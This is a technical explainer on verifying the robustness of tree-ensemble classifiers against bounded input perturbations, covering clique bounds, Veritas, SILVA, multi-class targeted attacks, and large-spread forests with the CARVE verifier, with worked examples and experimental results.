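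A safety margin solves the problem for summed scores. When a program adds $m$ numbers one after another in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about $m \times 6 \times 10^{-8}$ times the total of their absolute values. For 1,000 trees whose leaf scores have absolute values adding up to at most 50, the error is at most about 0.003. If the verifier looks for attacks that bring the exact sum below 0.003 instead of below 0, it will not miss a successful attack because of rounding in the additions, whatever the order of the trees. However, it can raise a false alarm on the rare input whose lowest reachable sum is between 0 and 0.003.

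## Bounding the summed score by graph search and interval analysis

A verifier can prove that an input is robust without computing the exact lowest sum an attacker can reach. A lower bound on that sum is enough if the bound is on the right side of the threshold. Several tools compute such bounds directly from the trees, without a general-purpose solver.

For simplicity, let the true class be $+1$, the threshold 0, and $k$ an $L_\infty$ budget. An attack succeeds if it brings the sum below 0. (If the true class is $-1$, every sign flips and the attacker wants the highest sum instead.)

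### The worst leaf of every tree

The cheapest bound treats each tree separately. Write $R_i$ for the set of reachable leaves of tree $i$ and $s_\ell$ for the score of leaf $\ell$. Every changed input $z$ within the budget lands in some reachable leaf of each tree, so

$$\hat{T}(z) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{\ell \in R_i} s_\ell .$$

Finding the reachable leaves takes one pass through each tree, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the ensemble. If no two trees test the same feature, the bound is exact, because under $L_\infty$ the attacker can move the input to the worst reachable leaf of each tree without affecting the others.

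Boosted trees usually share features, and then the bound can be far from the true value. Suppose tree A returns $-0.5$ if $x_1 \le 10$ and $+0.8$ otherwise, while tree B returns $+0.8$ if $x_1 \le 12$ and $-0.5$ otherwise. The input has $x_1 = 11$ and the budget is $k = 2$, so the attacker can set $x_1$ to any value from 9 to 13.

| Value of $x_1$ | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | $-0.5$ | $+0.8$ | $+0.3$ |
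| above 10, up to 12 | $+0.8$ | $+0.8$ | $+1.6$ |
| above 12, up to 13 | $+0.8$ | $-0.5$ | $+0.3$ |

Both $-0.5$ leaves are reachable, so the bound is $-1.0$ and the verifier raises an alarm. But a sum of $-1.0$ would need an $x_1$ that is at most 10 and also above 12. The lowest sum the attacker can really reach is $+0.3$, and the input is robust. (The two thresholds are 2 apart. With this budget, the large-spread condition would require a gap of more than 4.)

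*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* contains a similar pair of trees, in which one of the four combinations of leaves is impossible. VoTE, the tool it describes, discards impossible combinations and enumerates the rest. This works when few combinations remain, but 100 trees of depth 6 have up to $2^{600}$ combinations before VoTE discards any.

### A graph of compatible leaves

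In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) repair the bound by building a graph that records which leaves can occur together.

1. Work out the box of each leaf, and discard every leaf whose box lies outside the attacker's budget.
2. Draw a node for each remaining leaf and give it the leaf score as its weight. The nodes of one tree form one part of the graph.
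3. Draw an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap.

A *clique* is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf per tree. Chen and colleagues prove that a single changed input can reach a combination of leaves exactly when they form a clique with one leaf from every tree. The lowest reachable sum is therefore the weight of the lightest such clique. In the example, the two $-0.5$ leaves share no edge, and the lightest such clique weighs $+0.3$.

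The edges record only whether pairs of leaves overlap, but because leaves are boxes, any number of leaves that all overlap in pairs have a point in common. On any one feature, each box is an interval. If all the intervals overlap in pairs, the largest of their lower ends lies below the smallest of their upper ends, and every value between those two ends is in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. Discs lack this property, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

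The same argument covers $L_\infty$, where the attacker's region is a box, but fails under $L_1$, where the region is a diamond. In the three-stump example, the bad leaves' boxes overlap and each leaf is reachable with an $L_1$ budget of 2.6, but no single change within that budget reaches two of them. Chen and colleagues consider only $L_\infty$. Other researchers extended the method to the other norms in 2020.

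The graph also gives a more precise picture of how hard verification is. For $m$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, exact verification takes time at most

$$\min\{\,O(n^m),\; O((2mn)^d)\,\}.$$

With a fixed number of features, the second expression is polynomial in the size of the ensemble. This does not contradict the NP-hardness proof, because that proof needs a new feature for every variable of the formula. A polynomial computation can still be slow. Kumar's earthquake model has 2,380 leaves and only four features, and $(2 \times 2380)^4$ is about $5 \times 10^{14}$.

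### Merging trees in groups

Listing every clique is infeasible for a large ensemble, so Chen and colleagues divide the trees into groups of $T$, usually 2 to 4, and list the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a single merged node, whose box is the overlap of its leaves' boxes and whose weight is the sum of their scores. Because merged nodes are also boxes, the procedure can repeat with each group treated as a single part. After $L$ levels, the algorithm adds up the lowest node weight from each remaining part. This is the tree-by-tree bound applied to groups of trees, and it becomes exact once only one part is left.

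Adding two stumps to the example shows the bound improving. Tree C returns $+0.4$ if $x_1 \le 10$ and $-0.4$ otherwise. Tree D returns $-0.4$ if $x_1 \le 12$ and $+0.4$ otherwise. The sum at $x_1 = 11$ is now $+0.8$.

- Without merging, the bound is $-0.5 - 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.4 = -1.8$.
- Merging A with B and C with D gives $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$. Each pair's minimum is now correct, but A and B reach theirs outside the middle interval and C and D reach theirs inside it.
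- Merging all four gives $+0.3$, the true minimum, and proves robustness.

The choice of groups affects the bound. Merging A with C and B with D would have given $-0.2$ at the first level, but the algorithm takes the trees in order.

Chen and colleagues also describe a slightly tighter way to add up the parts. It uses dynamic programming to find, in linear time, the path through the parts with the lowest total weight, where each node must overlap the next. On the four single trees this gives $-0.5$. The path combines A's leaf for $x_1 \le 10$ with C's leaf for $x_1 > 10$. No input can reach both, but the method does not check this pair because A and C are not neighbours.

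In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested the clique method on nine datasets, using some XGBoost models trained normally and others trained for robustness. For each input, they ran a ten-step binary search for the largest budget at which the bound still proved robustness. They compared this budget with the size of the smallest successful attack, which the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues finds exactly. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the integer program took 68 minutes per input and the clique method took 1.29 seconds. The largest budget the clique method could prove safe averaged 0.0022, and the smallest successful attack averaged 0.0028.

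Across the nine normally trained models, the average provable budget ranged from 66% of the exact average for web spam to 100% for handwritten digits. For the four slowest datasets, including HIGGS and the digits, the exact average covers only 50 inputs instead of 500, so those ratios are rough.

They also tried the relaxed integer program. It took about 40% to 90% as long as the exact program but proved budgets only 12% to 31% as large. Allowing fractional blends of leaves evidently weakens the bound considerably on real boosted models.

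### Veritas: extending the most dangerous combination first

Merging is hard to control because the number of merged nodes multiplies at each level. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) timed merging on ten inputs from a forest-cover dataset. Two levels of pairwise merging took 0.43 seconds on average, three took 11 seconds, and four ran out of memory at 8 GiB after eight and a half minutes. Much of the work is also wasted, because merging lists harmless combinations of leaves as thoroughly as dangerous ones.

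Their own tool, Veritas, builds combinations one leaf at a time. A state $s$ is a choice of compatible leaves $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_j$ for the first $j$ trees, and its box is the overlap of their boxes. Veritas gives each state the value $f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$, where, for an attacker who wants a low sum,

$$g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{j} s_{\ell_i}, \qquad h(s) = \sum_{i=j+1}^{m} \min\{\, s_\ell : \ell \in R_i,\ \text{the box of } \ell \text{ overlaps the box of } s \,\}.$$

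The first term is the sum so far, and the second is the tree-by-tree bound for the remaining trees, restricted to leaves compatible with the choices already made. Veritas uses the standard search algorithm A*. It keeps a list of states, takes the one with the lowest $f$, and replaces it with its extensions, one for each compatible leaf of the next tree.

Completing a state never gives a sum below its $f$. Extending a state shrinks its box, which can only remove compatible leaves, so $f$ never decreases. The lowest $f$ on the list is therefore always a lower bound on the sum the attacker can reach, and the first complete combination to reach the top of the list has the minimum sum.

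On the four stumps the search goes like this:

| Step | States on the list, with their $f$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | no leaf chosen: $-1.8$ | $-1.8$ |
| Extend by tree A | $x_1 \le 10$: $+0.3$; $x_1 > 10$: $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| Extend the second state by tree B | $x_1 \le 10$: $+0.3$; $10 < x_1 \le 12$: $+0.8$; $x_1 > 12$: $+0.3$ | $+0.3$ |

The bound is now positive and the input is robust. Veritas has never had to branch on trees C and D.

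Complete combinations give an upper bound on the minimum. Any point in the box of a complete combination is an input with exactly that sum, so the minimum can be no higher than the lowest sum found so far. If that sum is negative, the verifier has found an attack. Plain A* may take a long time to find a complete combination, so Veritas can also run a relaxed version that multiplies $h$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which favours states with many trees already decided. This version finds complete combinations quickly, but they may not have the lowest sum.

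A user can therefore stop Veritas at any moment. A positive lower bound proves robustness, and a negative upper bound proves that an attack exists. If neither holds, the gap between the bounds measures the remaining uncertainty. The clique method produces a concrete attack only if it keeps merging until a single part remains.

In 2021, Devos and colleagues compared the three approaches on seven datasets, using the same numbers and depths of trees as Chen and colleagues. They used the original implementation of the clique method and rewrote the integer program for a newer version of the Gurobi solver. The percentages below are average provable budgets as a share of the exact smallest attack, and the times are in seconds per input.

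| Dataset | Integer program (exact) | Clique merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37.3 s | 56.9%, 2.88 s | 99.2%, 0.505 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 85.2 s | 86.8%, 0.253 s | 90.8%, 6.47 s |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 46.3%, 2.87 s | 88.1%, 1.45 s |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 90%, 2.82 s | 99.5%, 0.33 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30.2 s | 83.5%, 4.26 s | 85.5%, 2.21 s |
| Web spam | 36.2 s | 68.5%, 1.17 s | 94.7%, 1.34 s |
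| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.66 s | 91.7%, 0.0707 s | 95.1%, 1.6 s |

Veritas proves the larger budget on every dataset, though the difference is small on the digits and Veritas takes 25 times as long on the clothing images. In the last row, the model has 1,000 trees, yet the exact program is still faster and more precise than Veritas. Devos and colleagues could not explain why.

The integer program also produces upper and lower bounds while it runs, but they converge too late to be of much use. It ran for 114 hours over all the experiments, and stopping it as soon as the two bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas ran for 2.7 hours, and its answer was within 20% of the exact value in 82% of cases.

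The same search can start from a region of the input space instead of the neighbourhood of one input. Devos and colleagues used Veritas to find the shots from outside the penalty area for which a football model predicts the highest chance of a goal. Some of these shots were from next to the corner flags. The training data had 11 shots from there, 8 of which were goals, probably because the people who labelled the matches counted such a kick as a shot only if it went in or forced a save. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use Veritas instead of a logic solver to check tree ensembles that choose actions (*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*).

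### SILVA: splitting the attacker's box

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) uses *abstract interpretation*, a method from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once and tracks a simple shape containing all the possible results. The paper's tool, SILVA, uses boxes as these shapes.

1. Start with a single box, the attacker's region.
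2. For each box, find the reachable leaves in every tree. Add up the lowest scores and the highest scores to get an interval that contains every possible sum.
3. If the interval lies entirely above 0, the box is safe. If it lies entirely below 0, every input in the box is an attack, and SILVA reports the box and stops.
4. If the interval contains 0, split the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeat.

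For the four stumps, the box from 9 to 13 gives the interval from $-1.8$ to $+2.4$. Splitting by tree A produces a safe box from 9 to 10, where the sum is exactly $+0.3$, and a box from 10 to 13 with the interval from $-0.5$ to $+1.6$. Splitting the second box by tree B gives two safe boxes with sums of $+0.8$ and $+0.3$.

The lower ends of these intervals equal the values of $f$ in Veritas, so the two tools compute the same bound and differ mainly in the order in which they refine it. SILVA works through the trees one by one and splits every unsettled box, while Veritas always expands the worst remaining state next. On a robust input this makes little difference, because every box with a negative lower end has to be split. The order matters when there is an attack to find or when time runs out. SILVA's implementation also uses a heuristic to look first at the boxes that seem most likely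 to contain an attack.

Ranzato and Zanella prove that SILVA is exact if each split tests one feature and the attacker's region is a box. Under $L_1$ or $L_2$, verifying a box drawn around the region would still be sound but would raise false alarms. In the worst case, SILVA has to go through one enormous tree, which *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes as all the trees stacked on top of each other. Calzavara and colleagues warn that SILVA's memory use, as well as its running time, can then make verification infeasible.

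Intervals can be added whatever the scores represent, so SILVA supports all the common ways of combining trees: one vote per tree, averaged probabilities, and the summed scores of boosted models. It counts a tie as a change of answer. In one of the paper's examples, changing pixels by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale changes the result for a correctly classified image of a 7 to a tie between 2 and 7, which SILVA reports as an attack.

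One tool handles several rules, so Ranzato and Zanella could time verification under both voting and averaging, using forests trained with the same settings. The table shows their 2020 times for all 10,000 MNIST test images, with pixel changes of at most 1.

| Forest | One vote per tree | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 trees of depth 5 | 3.0 s | 3.6 s |
| 50 trees of depth 5 | 40.8 s | 662.9 s |
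| 25 trees of depth 25 | 22.5 s | 24.4 s |

With 50 shallow trees, verifying the average took 16 times as long as verifying the vote. With a different criterion for choosing splits, it took 12 times as long (811.9 seconds versus 67.4). With deep trees, where averaging is nearly the same as counting votes, the times were almost equal. These results are consistent with real-valued scores slowing verification down. However, part of the gap may arise because the averaging forest was stable on more images (18.3% versus 12.7% for the voting forest), and stable images take longer to verify.

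On boosted models of the same digits, SILVA checked all 10,000 images against 100 trees of depth 10 in 147 seconds, compared with 974 seconds for VoTE, and proved robustness on 93.0%. With 150 trees, SILVA took 9,459 seconds and left under 1% of the images undecided, while VoTE exceeded its seven-hour limit. VeriGB, the Z3-based verifier, had timed out on 60% of digits for 100 trees of depth 10 with the same limit on pixel changes, but this comparison is rough because its models came from different training runs.

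The two exact tools, SILVA and VoTE, reported robustness figures up to 3.6 percentage points apart. Ranzato and Zanella had retrained the models, which accounts for small differences in accuracy, but they could not explain such a large gap in robustness.

Devos and colleagues point out that a change of 1 in 255 is the easiest setting. Ranzato and Zanella also tested a dataset of electric-motor signals with 48 features and 11 classes, where each feature could change by 1% of its range. For 10,000 inputs, a random forest of 30 trees of depth 5 took 20 seconds, and a boosted model of the same nominal size took 1,031 seconds. At depth 7, the boosted model took almost seven hours. A few inputs caused most of the delay. With 25 boosted trees of depth 7, SILVA settled 99.8% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but one took about 23 minutes.

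### Several classes, several sums

With more than two classes, a boosted model predicts the class with the highest sum. The usual way to apply a two-class verifier is to compare two classes at a time. Flipping the sign of every leaf score in one class's trees and combining those trees with the other class's trees gives a single ensemble whose sum is the difference between the two classes' sums.

This reduction is correct for ordinary robustness. If the true class is $y$, the model is wrong exactly when some other class has a higher sum, so it is enough to check each other class against $y$ separately. Chen and colleagues do this and take the smallest of the resulting budgets.

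In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a particular class $a$, for example to have malware pass as a text editor. Class $a$ must score higher than every other class on the same input, but the reduction checks $a$ against each other class separately, and each check may succeed on a different input.

*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives an example with three classes and three trees that test age, height and body mass index. At a height of 175, the summed scores for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 15, 6 and 18. At a height of 201, with the other features unchanged, they are 16, 20 and 8. Class 0 beats class 1 on the first input and class 2 on the second, so both pairwise checks succeed even though no input makes the model predict class 0.

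To measure how often this happens, Devos and colleagues took 500 correctly classified inputs from each of four test folds on seven datasets and tried every wrong class as a target, which made 136,000 problems. They kept the models small, with 5 to 20 trees per class for the boosted ones, so that no search would time out. For boosted models, the reduction failed to settle between 7% and 30% of the problems on the six real datasets, and 1.8% on a synthetic one with two features. For random forests, it failed to settle 9% to 27% on the real datasets and 5.3% on the synthetic one.

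The paper's abstract calls these results incorrect, but its tables call them inconclusive, which is more accurate. In these cases every pairwise check succeeded, but none of the inputs found was classified as the target. For some of the problems, an attack did exist. If a verifier reported an attack in every such case, its only errors would be false alarms, which for boosted models would range from about 0% of problems on MNIST to 16% on a dataset of printed letters. The reduction remains sound because the targeted attack is impossible if even one pairwise check fails.

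The corrected formulation puts all the classes into one objective. Writing $\hat{T}_c$ for the summed score of class $c$, Veritas now looks for

$$\max_{z}\Big[\hat{T}_a(z) - \max_{c \ne a} \hat{T}_c(z)\Big]$$

over all inputs $z$ within the budget. The attack is possible exactly when this is positive. To guide the search, Veritas adds up the highest reachable leaf scores for class $a$ and the lowest reachable ones for each rival, and subtracts the largest rival total. This can only overestimate what the attacker can achieve, so the guarantees of the two-class search carry over. The formulation also covers ordinary robustness. If the smallest value of $\hat{T}_y(z) - \max_{c \ne y} \hat{T}_c(z)$ is positive, the model answers $y$ throughout the region.

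The correction makes verification slower for boosted models, because a pairwise check involves only two classes' trees and the new search has to consider the trees of all the classes together. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the new search averaged 0.84 seconds per problem, while the pairwise checks together took less than 0.005 seconds. The random forest for the same digits has a single set of trees whose leaves hold scores for every class, so the two approaches took about the same time on it, 1.09 and 1.13 seconds.

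## Large-spread forests with majority voting

The exact verifiers described so far accept any tree ensemble, so they will always run out of time on some. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues identified a class of forests for which exact verification is provably fast, and wrote a training algorithm that produces only forests of that class. They call this approach *verifiable learning*. Researchers had already trained neural networks to be easier to verify, for example by encouraging sparse weights, but they could only measure the speed-up on particular networks. For a forest in the restricted class, by contrast, a theorem bounds the verification time on every input.

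The forests decide by hard majority voting, with an odd number of trees $m$.

### The large-spread condition

A forest is *large-spread* for a budget $k$ if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than $2k$ apart. Formally, the *p-spread* of a forest $T$ is

$$\psi_p(T) = \min\{\,\|v - v'\|_p : v \text{ and } v' \text{ are thresholds on the same feature in different trees}\,\},$$

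and the forest is large-spread if $\psi_p(T) > 2k$. Thresholds within one tree may be as close together as they like. Different trees may also share a feature, provided that they split it in places far enough apart.

The distance between two thresholds is $|v - v'|$ under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, so a forest that meets the condition for one of these norms meets it for all three. The condition is stricter under $L_0$, where the distance between two different numbers is always 1. This is never more than $2k$ when the attacker can change at least one feature, so no two trees can test the same feature.

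Checking the condition is cheap. For each feature, one sorts the thresholds and measures the gaps between neighbours that come from different trees.

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that test $x_1$ against 10, 12 and 17, and a budget of 2. The thresholds 12 and 17 are 5 apart, which is more than twice the budget. The attacker can cross only 12 at $x_1 = 14$, only 17 at $x_1 = 16$, and neither at $x_1 = 15$. The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close, and at $x_1 = 11$ they produce the conflict that made the tree-by-tree bound inaccurate in the previous section.

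### Why attacks on different trees can be added

The proof rests on one fact: for a given input $x$, the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree.

1. Changing feature $f$ affects a tree only if the value crosses one of that tree's thresholds on $f$.
2. Under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, no single feature can move by more than $k$. Every threshold that the value can cross therefore lies within $k$ of $x_f$.
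3. Suppose the value can cross a threshold $v$ in one tree and a threshold $v'$ in another. Then $|v - v'| \le |v - x_f| + |x_f - v'| \le 2k$.
4. The large-spread condition excludes this, so all the thresholds on $f$ within the attacker's reach belong to a single tree.

Under $L_0$ a value can move any distance, but only one tree tests the feature, so the same conclusion holds. (In the slides of their conference talk, Calzavara and colleagues ask for a gap of "at least" $2k$ instead of more than $2k$. For the other norms that is also enough. A value equal to a threshold still goes left, so an upward attack has to pass the threshold, and two thresholds that are both within reach are always strictly less than $2k$ apart.)

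Attacks on different trees can therefore be combined. Let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the smallest changes that make trees $i$ and $j$, respectively, vote for the wrong class. Each changes only features that have to cross a threshold in its own tree, so the two have no feature in common, and neither affects the path through the other tree. The input $x + \delta_i + \delta_j$ therefore makes both trees vote for the wrong class, and it is a valid attack if the combined change is within the budget.

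Conversely, any change that flips several trees can be split into parts that have no feature in common, each of which flips one tree. The part for each tree keeps only the features whose thresholds the change crosses in that tree. So the attacker can't save anything by attacking several trees at once, as would be possible if two trees had the same threshold and one move crossed both.

When changes have no feature in common, the size of their sum depends only on their separate sizes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_q$:

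| Norm | Size of the combined change |
|---|---|
| $L_0$ | $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_q$ |
| $L_p$, for $p = 1, 2, \dots$ | $(\Delta_1^p + \dots + \Delta_q^p)^{1/p}$ |
| $L_\infty$ | the largest of $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_q$ |

A verifier can therefore forget the changes themselves and keep one number for each tree, the size of the cheapest change that flips it.

### Finding the cheapest wrong leaf

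To push an input into a leaf, the attacker has to get every feature into the leaf's box. If the box allows values of feature $i$ above $l_i$ and up to $r_i$, the smallest change needed is zero when $x_i$ is already in that range, $x_i - r_i$ when it is too high, and slightly more than $l_i - x_i$ when it is too low, because the box does not include $l_i$ itself. Calzavara and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' 2019 formula left out this small extra amount.

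The obvious method writes out the whole box at every node, which takes $O(nd)$ time for $n$ nodes and $d$ features. This is wasteful for images with 784 pixels, because each split changes only one side of the box. The faster method keeps one box for the whole traversal, along with the distance $\Delta$ from the input to that box.

At a node that tests feature $f$, the traversal narrows the interval for $f$ and leaves the rest of the box alone. If the distance in feature $f$ was $\delta_f$ before the split and is $\delta'_f$ after it, the new value of $\Delta$ is

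$$\Delta' = \big(\Delta^p - \delta_f^{\,p} + \delta_f'^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}.$$

Under $L_0$ the update only adjusts the count of features that have to move. Under $L_\infty$ it is $\Delta' = \max(\Delta, \delta'_f)$, which is correct because narrowing an interval cannot bring it closer to the input. After visiting both subtrees, the traversal restores the old interval and goes back up. Each node takes constant time, so a tree with $n$ nodes takes $O(n)$ time. This extends the linear traversal of Chen and colleagues, which handled only $L_\infty$, to every norm.

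The two-level tree from the first section can serve as an example if each leaf holds a vote. It tests $x_1 \le 10$ at the root, then $x_2 \le 5$ on the left and $x_2 \le 8$ on the right. The input is $(12, 7)$ with true class $+1$, values again change in steps of 0.1, and the norm is $L_1$.

| Leaf | Distance in $x_1$ | Distance in $x_2$ | $\Delta$ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 10$, $x_2 \le 5$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | $+1$ |
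| $x_1 \le 10$, $x_2 > 5$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | $-1$ |
| $x_1 > 10$, $x_2 \le 8$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $+1$ |
| $x_1 > 10$, $x_2 > 8$ | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | $-1$ |

Going left at the root raises $\Delta$ to 2, and the two leaves on that side add 2 and 0. The traversal then restores the interval for $x_1$, goes right with $\Delta = 0$, and reaches the other two leaves. Two of the four leaves vote for the wrong class, and the smallest perturbation that reaches either of them has size 1.1.

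### The sorting algorithm

The complete verifier, which Calzavara and colleagues call CARVE, takes an input $x$ with true class $y$ and does the following.

1. Run the forest on $x$. If it does not return $y$, the input is not robust.
2. Traverse every tree and record the cost $\Delta_i$ of its cheapest wrong leaf, ignoring leaves that cost more than $k$. A tree that already votes for the wrong class has a cost of 0.
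3. If fewer than $(m+1)/2$ trees have a wrong leaf within the budget, the input is robust, because the attacker cannot win a majority.
4. Otherwise, sort the costs, take the $(m+1)/2$ smallest, and combine them by the rule for the norm.
5. The input is robust exactly when the combined cost is greater than $k$.

With $N$ nodes in the whole forest, the traversals take $O(N)$ time and the sorting takes $O(m \log m)$, for a total of $O(N + m \log m)$. A forest of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, so the computation is small. Under $L_\infty$, sorting is unnecessary because every recorded value is at most $k$, and so is their maximum. The input is therefore robust exactly when step 3 finds too few trees.

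The voting forest of three stumps from the first section is large-spread because its trees test three different features. Under $L_1$, reaching the wrong leaves takes changes of size 1.6, 1.6 and 2.6. A budget of 2.6 is enough to reach any one of them, but an attack needs a majority, which is two trees. The two smallest changes total $1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2$, so the input is robust at a budget of 2.6. It is not robust at 3.2, where combining the two changes gives the attack $(1.6,\ 1.6,\ 0)$. The rules for the other norms likewise give the smallest successful budgets listed for the vote in the first section.

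The algorithm is exact because attacks can be combined and split. If the combined size of the separate changes is at most $k$, their sum is a real attack. Conversely, any attack splits into one part for each tree it flips. The part that flips tree $i$ has size at least $\Delta_i$, so the whole attack is at least as large as the smallest combination of changes that flips a majority.

Both directions depend on the large-spread condition. Suppose the second stump tested $x_1 \le 1.5$, like the first. Under $L_1$ with a budget of 2, the algorithm would add 1.6 and 1.6 and report the input as robust. But raising $x_1$ to 1.6 flips both trees at once, so that result would be wrong. Under $L_\infty$, however, the algorithm is sound for any voting forest, because a change that flips a tree is never smaller than the distance recorded for that tree. Without large spread it can still raise false alarms,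 as it would for the thresholds 10 and 12 above if those two trees decided the majority. CARVE assumes that the forest is large-spread, so someone has to check this before relying on its answers.

### What the proof uses about voting

The argument about thresholds and features depends on which leaves the attacker can reach together, so it would be the same if the leaves held real-valued scores instead of votes. Voting matters in only two places, both of which concern what the attacker gains.

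Under majority voting, a tree casts one vote for the wrong class whichever wrong leaf the input reaches. The attacker therefore needs to consider only the wrong leaf that takes the smallest perturbation to reach, and the verifier can reduce the tree to a single number, the size of that perturbation.

Every flipped tree also counts equally toward the majority. Suppose an attack flips one tree and leaves alone another that needs a smaller perturbation. Flipping the second tree instead keeps the number of flipped trees the same and cannot increase the size of the combined perturbation under any of the norms. Repeating this swap leads to the $(m+1)/2$ trees that need the smallest perturbations, so these are always the best targets. The verifier can therefore find them by sorting the trees, without comparing one set of trees with another.

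The second step fails even with weighted voting. Under $L_1$, a tree that has three votes and takes a perturbation of size 2 to flip is a better target than two trees that have one vote each and take 1.5 each. With leaf scores, the first step also fails, because a small perturbation of the input can reach a leaf that barely changes the sum, while a larger one can reach a leaf in the same tree that changes it a lot.

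### Training a large-spread forest

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread forests. The simplest remedy would be to train a big forest and keep only trees that are compatible with one another, but Calzavara and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. Their proof is by reduction from the problem of finding a clique of a given size in a graph.

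The construction has one tree for each node of the graph. For every pair of nodes not joined by an edge, it adds a feature that both nodes' trees test with the same threshold of 1. Trees share no other features. A set of trees is large-spread exactly when no two of them share a feature, which means that their nodes form a clique. This holds even for an attacker with a budget of zero.

A good heuristic might still get around this, but in random forests trained with scikit-learn on the datasets tested, every pair of trees violated the large-spread condition. A few important features appear in many of the trees, often with identical thresholds, so selecting trees from a trained forest is not enough on its own to produce a large-spread ensemble.

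Their training algorithm, LSE, therefore also moves thresholds. To obtain $m$ trees, it goes through these steps:

1. Train an ordinary random forest with two, four or six times as many trees as needed, and start the new forest with one of them, chosen at random.
2. Among the remaining trees, find the one with the fewest features in conflict with the new forest, and add it provisionally.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, draw a random amount, subtract it from the lower threshold and add it to the higher one.
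4. Moving a threshold may create a conflict with a third tree, so repeat step 3 over the whole forest until no conflicts remain. If some are left after a fixed number of rounds (100 or 500 in the experiments), discard the tree.
5. Return to step 2 until the forest has $m$ trees or the candidates run out. In the second case training has failed.

The random amount comes from either the range $0.5k$ to $k$ or the range $k$ to $1.5k$. With $k = 2$, the thresholds 10 and 12 must be more than $2k = 4$ apart. Drawing 1.5 moves them to 8.5 and 13.5, which resolves the conflict. The lower range moves two identical thresholds at most $2k$ apart, so they always need a second round with that range.

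The forest can lose accuracy because the algorithm changes the thresholds but not the votes in the leaves. Training inputs between the old and new thresholds now go to the other side of the split, where the votes were chosen without them. The required spacing between thresholds can also reduce accuracy by limiting how many trees can use a feature. On a feature scaled from 0 to 1, with $k = 0.015$, thresholds from different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use the feature, however informative it is.

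For larger forests, Calzavara and colleagues add a step they call hierarchical training. They divide the features into up to six groups, train a smaller large-spread forest on each group, and merge the results. For instance, four groups with 25 trees each give a forest of 100. Trees from different groups test different features, so they cannot conflict. However, each tree can use only its own group's features, so it may miss patterns that involve features from two groups. In more than half of the settings they tried, the best forest came from a single group containing all the features. The main exception was Webspam, where all the forests of 101 trees used five or six groups.

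They also considered enforcing the condition while training each tree, by excluding thresholds too close to those already in use, and training trees on separated parts of the data. They chose pruning because it can start from a forest trained with an existing library.

### The 2023 experiments

Calzavara and colleagues used four two-class datasets and kept 30% of each for testing. They reduced Fashion-MNIST to T-shirts and dresses (13,866 images) and MNIST to the digits 2 and 6 (14,000 images). REWEMA is a malware dataset with 6,271 examples and 630 features, and Webspam has 350,000 web pages with 254 features. They trained small forests of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 4 and large ones of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6.

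The experiments used three $L_\infty$ budgets per dataset, with a separate large-spread forest trained for each budget. CARVE checked these forests. SILVA, the interval-based verifier, checked ordinary random forests of the same size, also with majority voting, with a limit of one second per input. The table gives the results for the large forests at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Dataset | Budget $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
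|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The large-spread condition did not reduce accuracy on the digits, but on the malware data it lowered the large forest's accuracy by nine points even at the smallest budget. The large-spread forest was within three points of the ordinary one in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, size and budget. The six larger losses all came from forests of 101 trees.

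On REWEMA, going from 25 to 101 trees raised the accuracy of ordinary forests from 88% to 98%, but that of large-spread forests never rose above 89%. On Webspam with the largest budget, the large-spread forest with 101 trees was both less accurate than the one with 25 (85% versus 89%) and less robust (82% versus 85%). Each extra tree has to fit its thresholds into the gaps left by the others, and beyond some size the harm from this constraint evidently outweighs the benefit of another vote. Calzavara and colleagues later found that boosted models trained under the large-spread condition kept far more accuracy on Webspam, so the condition does not make the loss there unavoidable.

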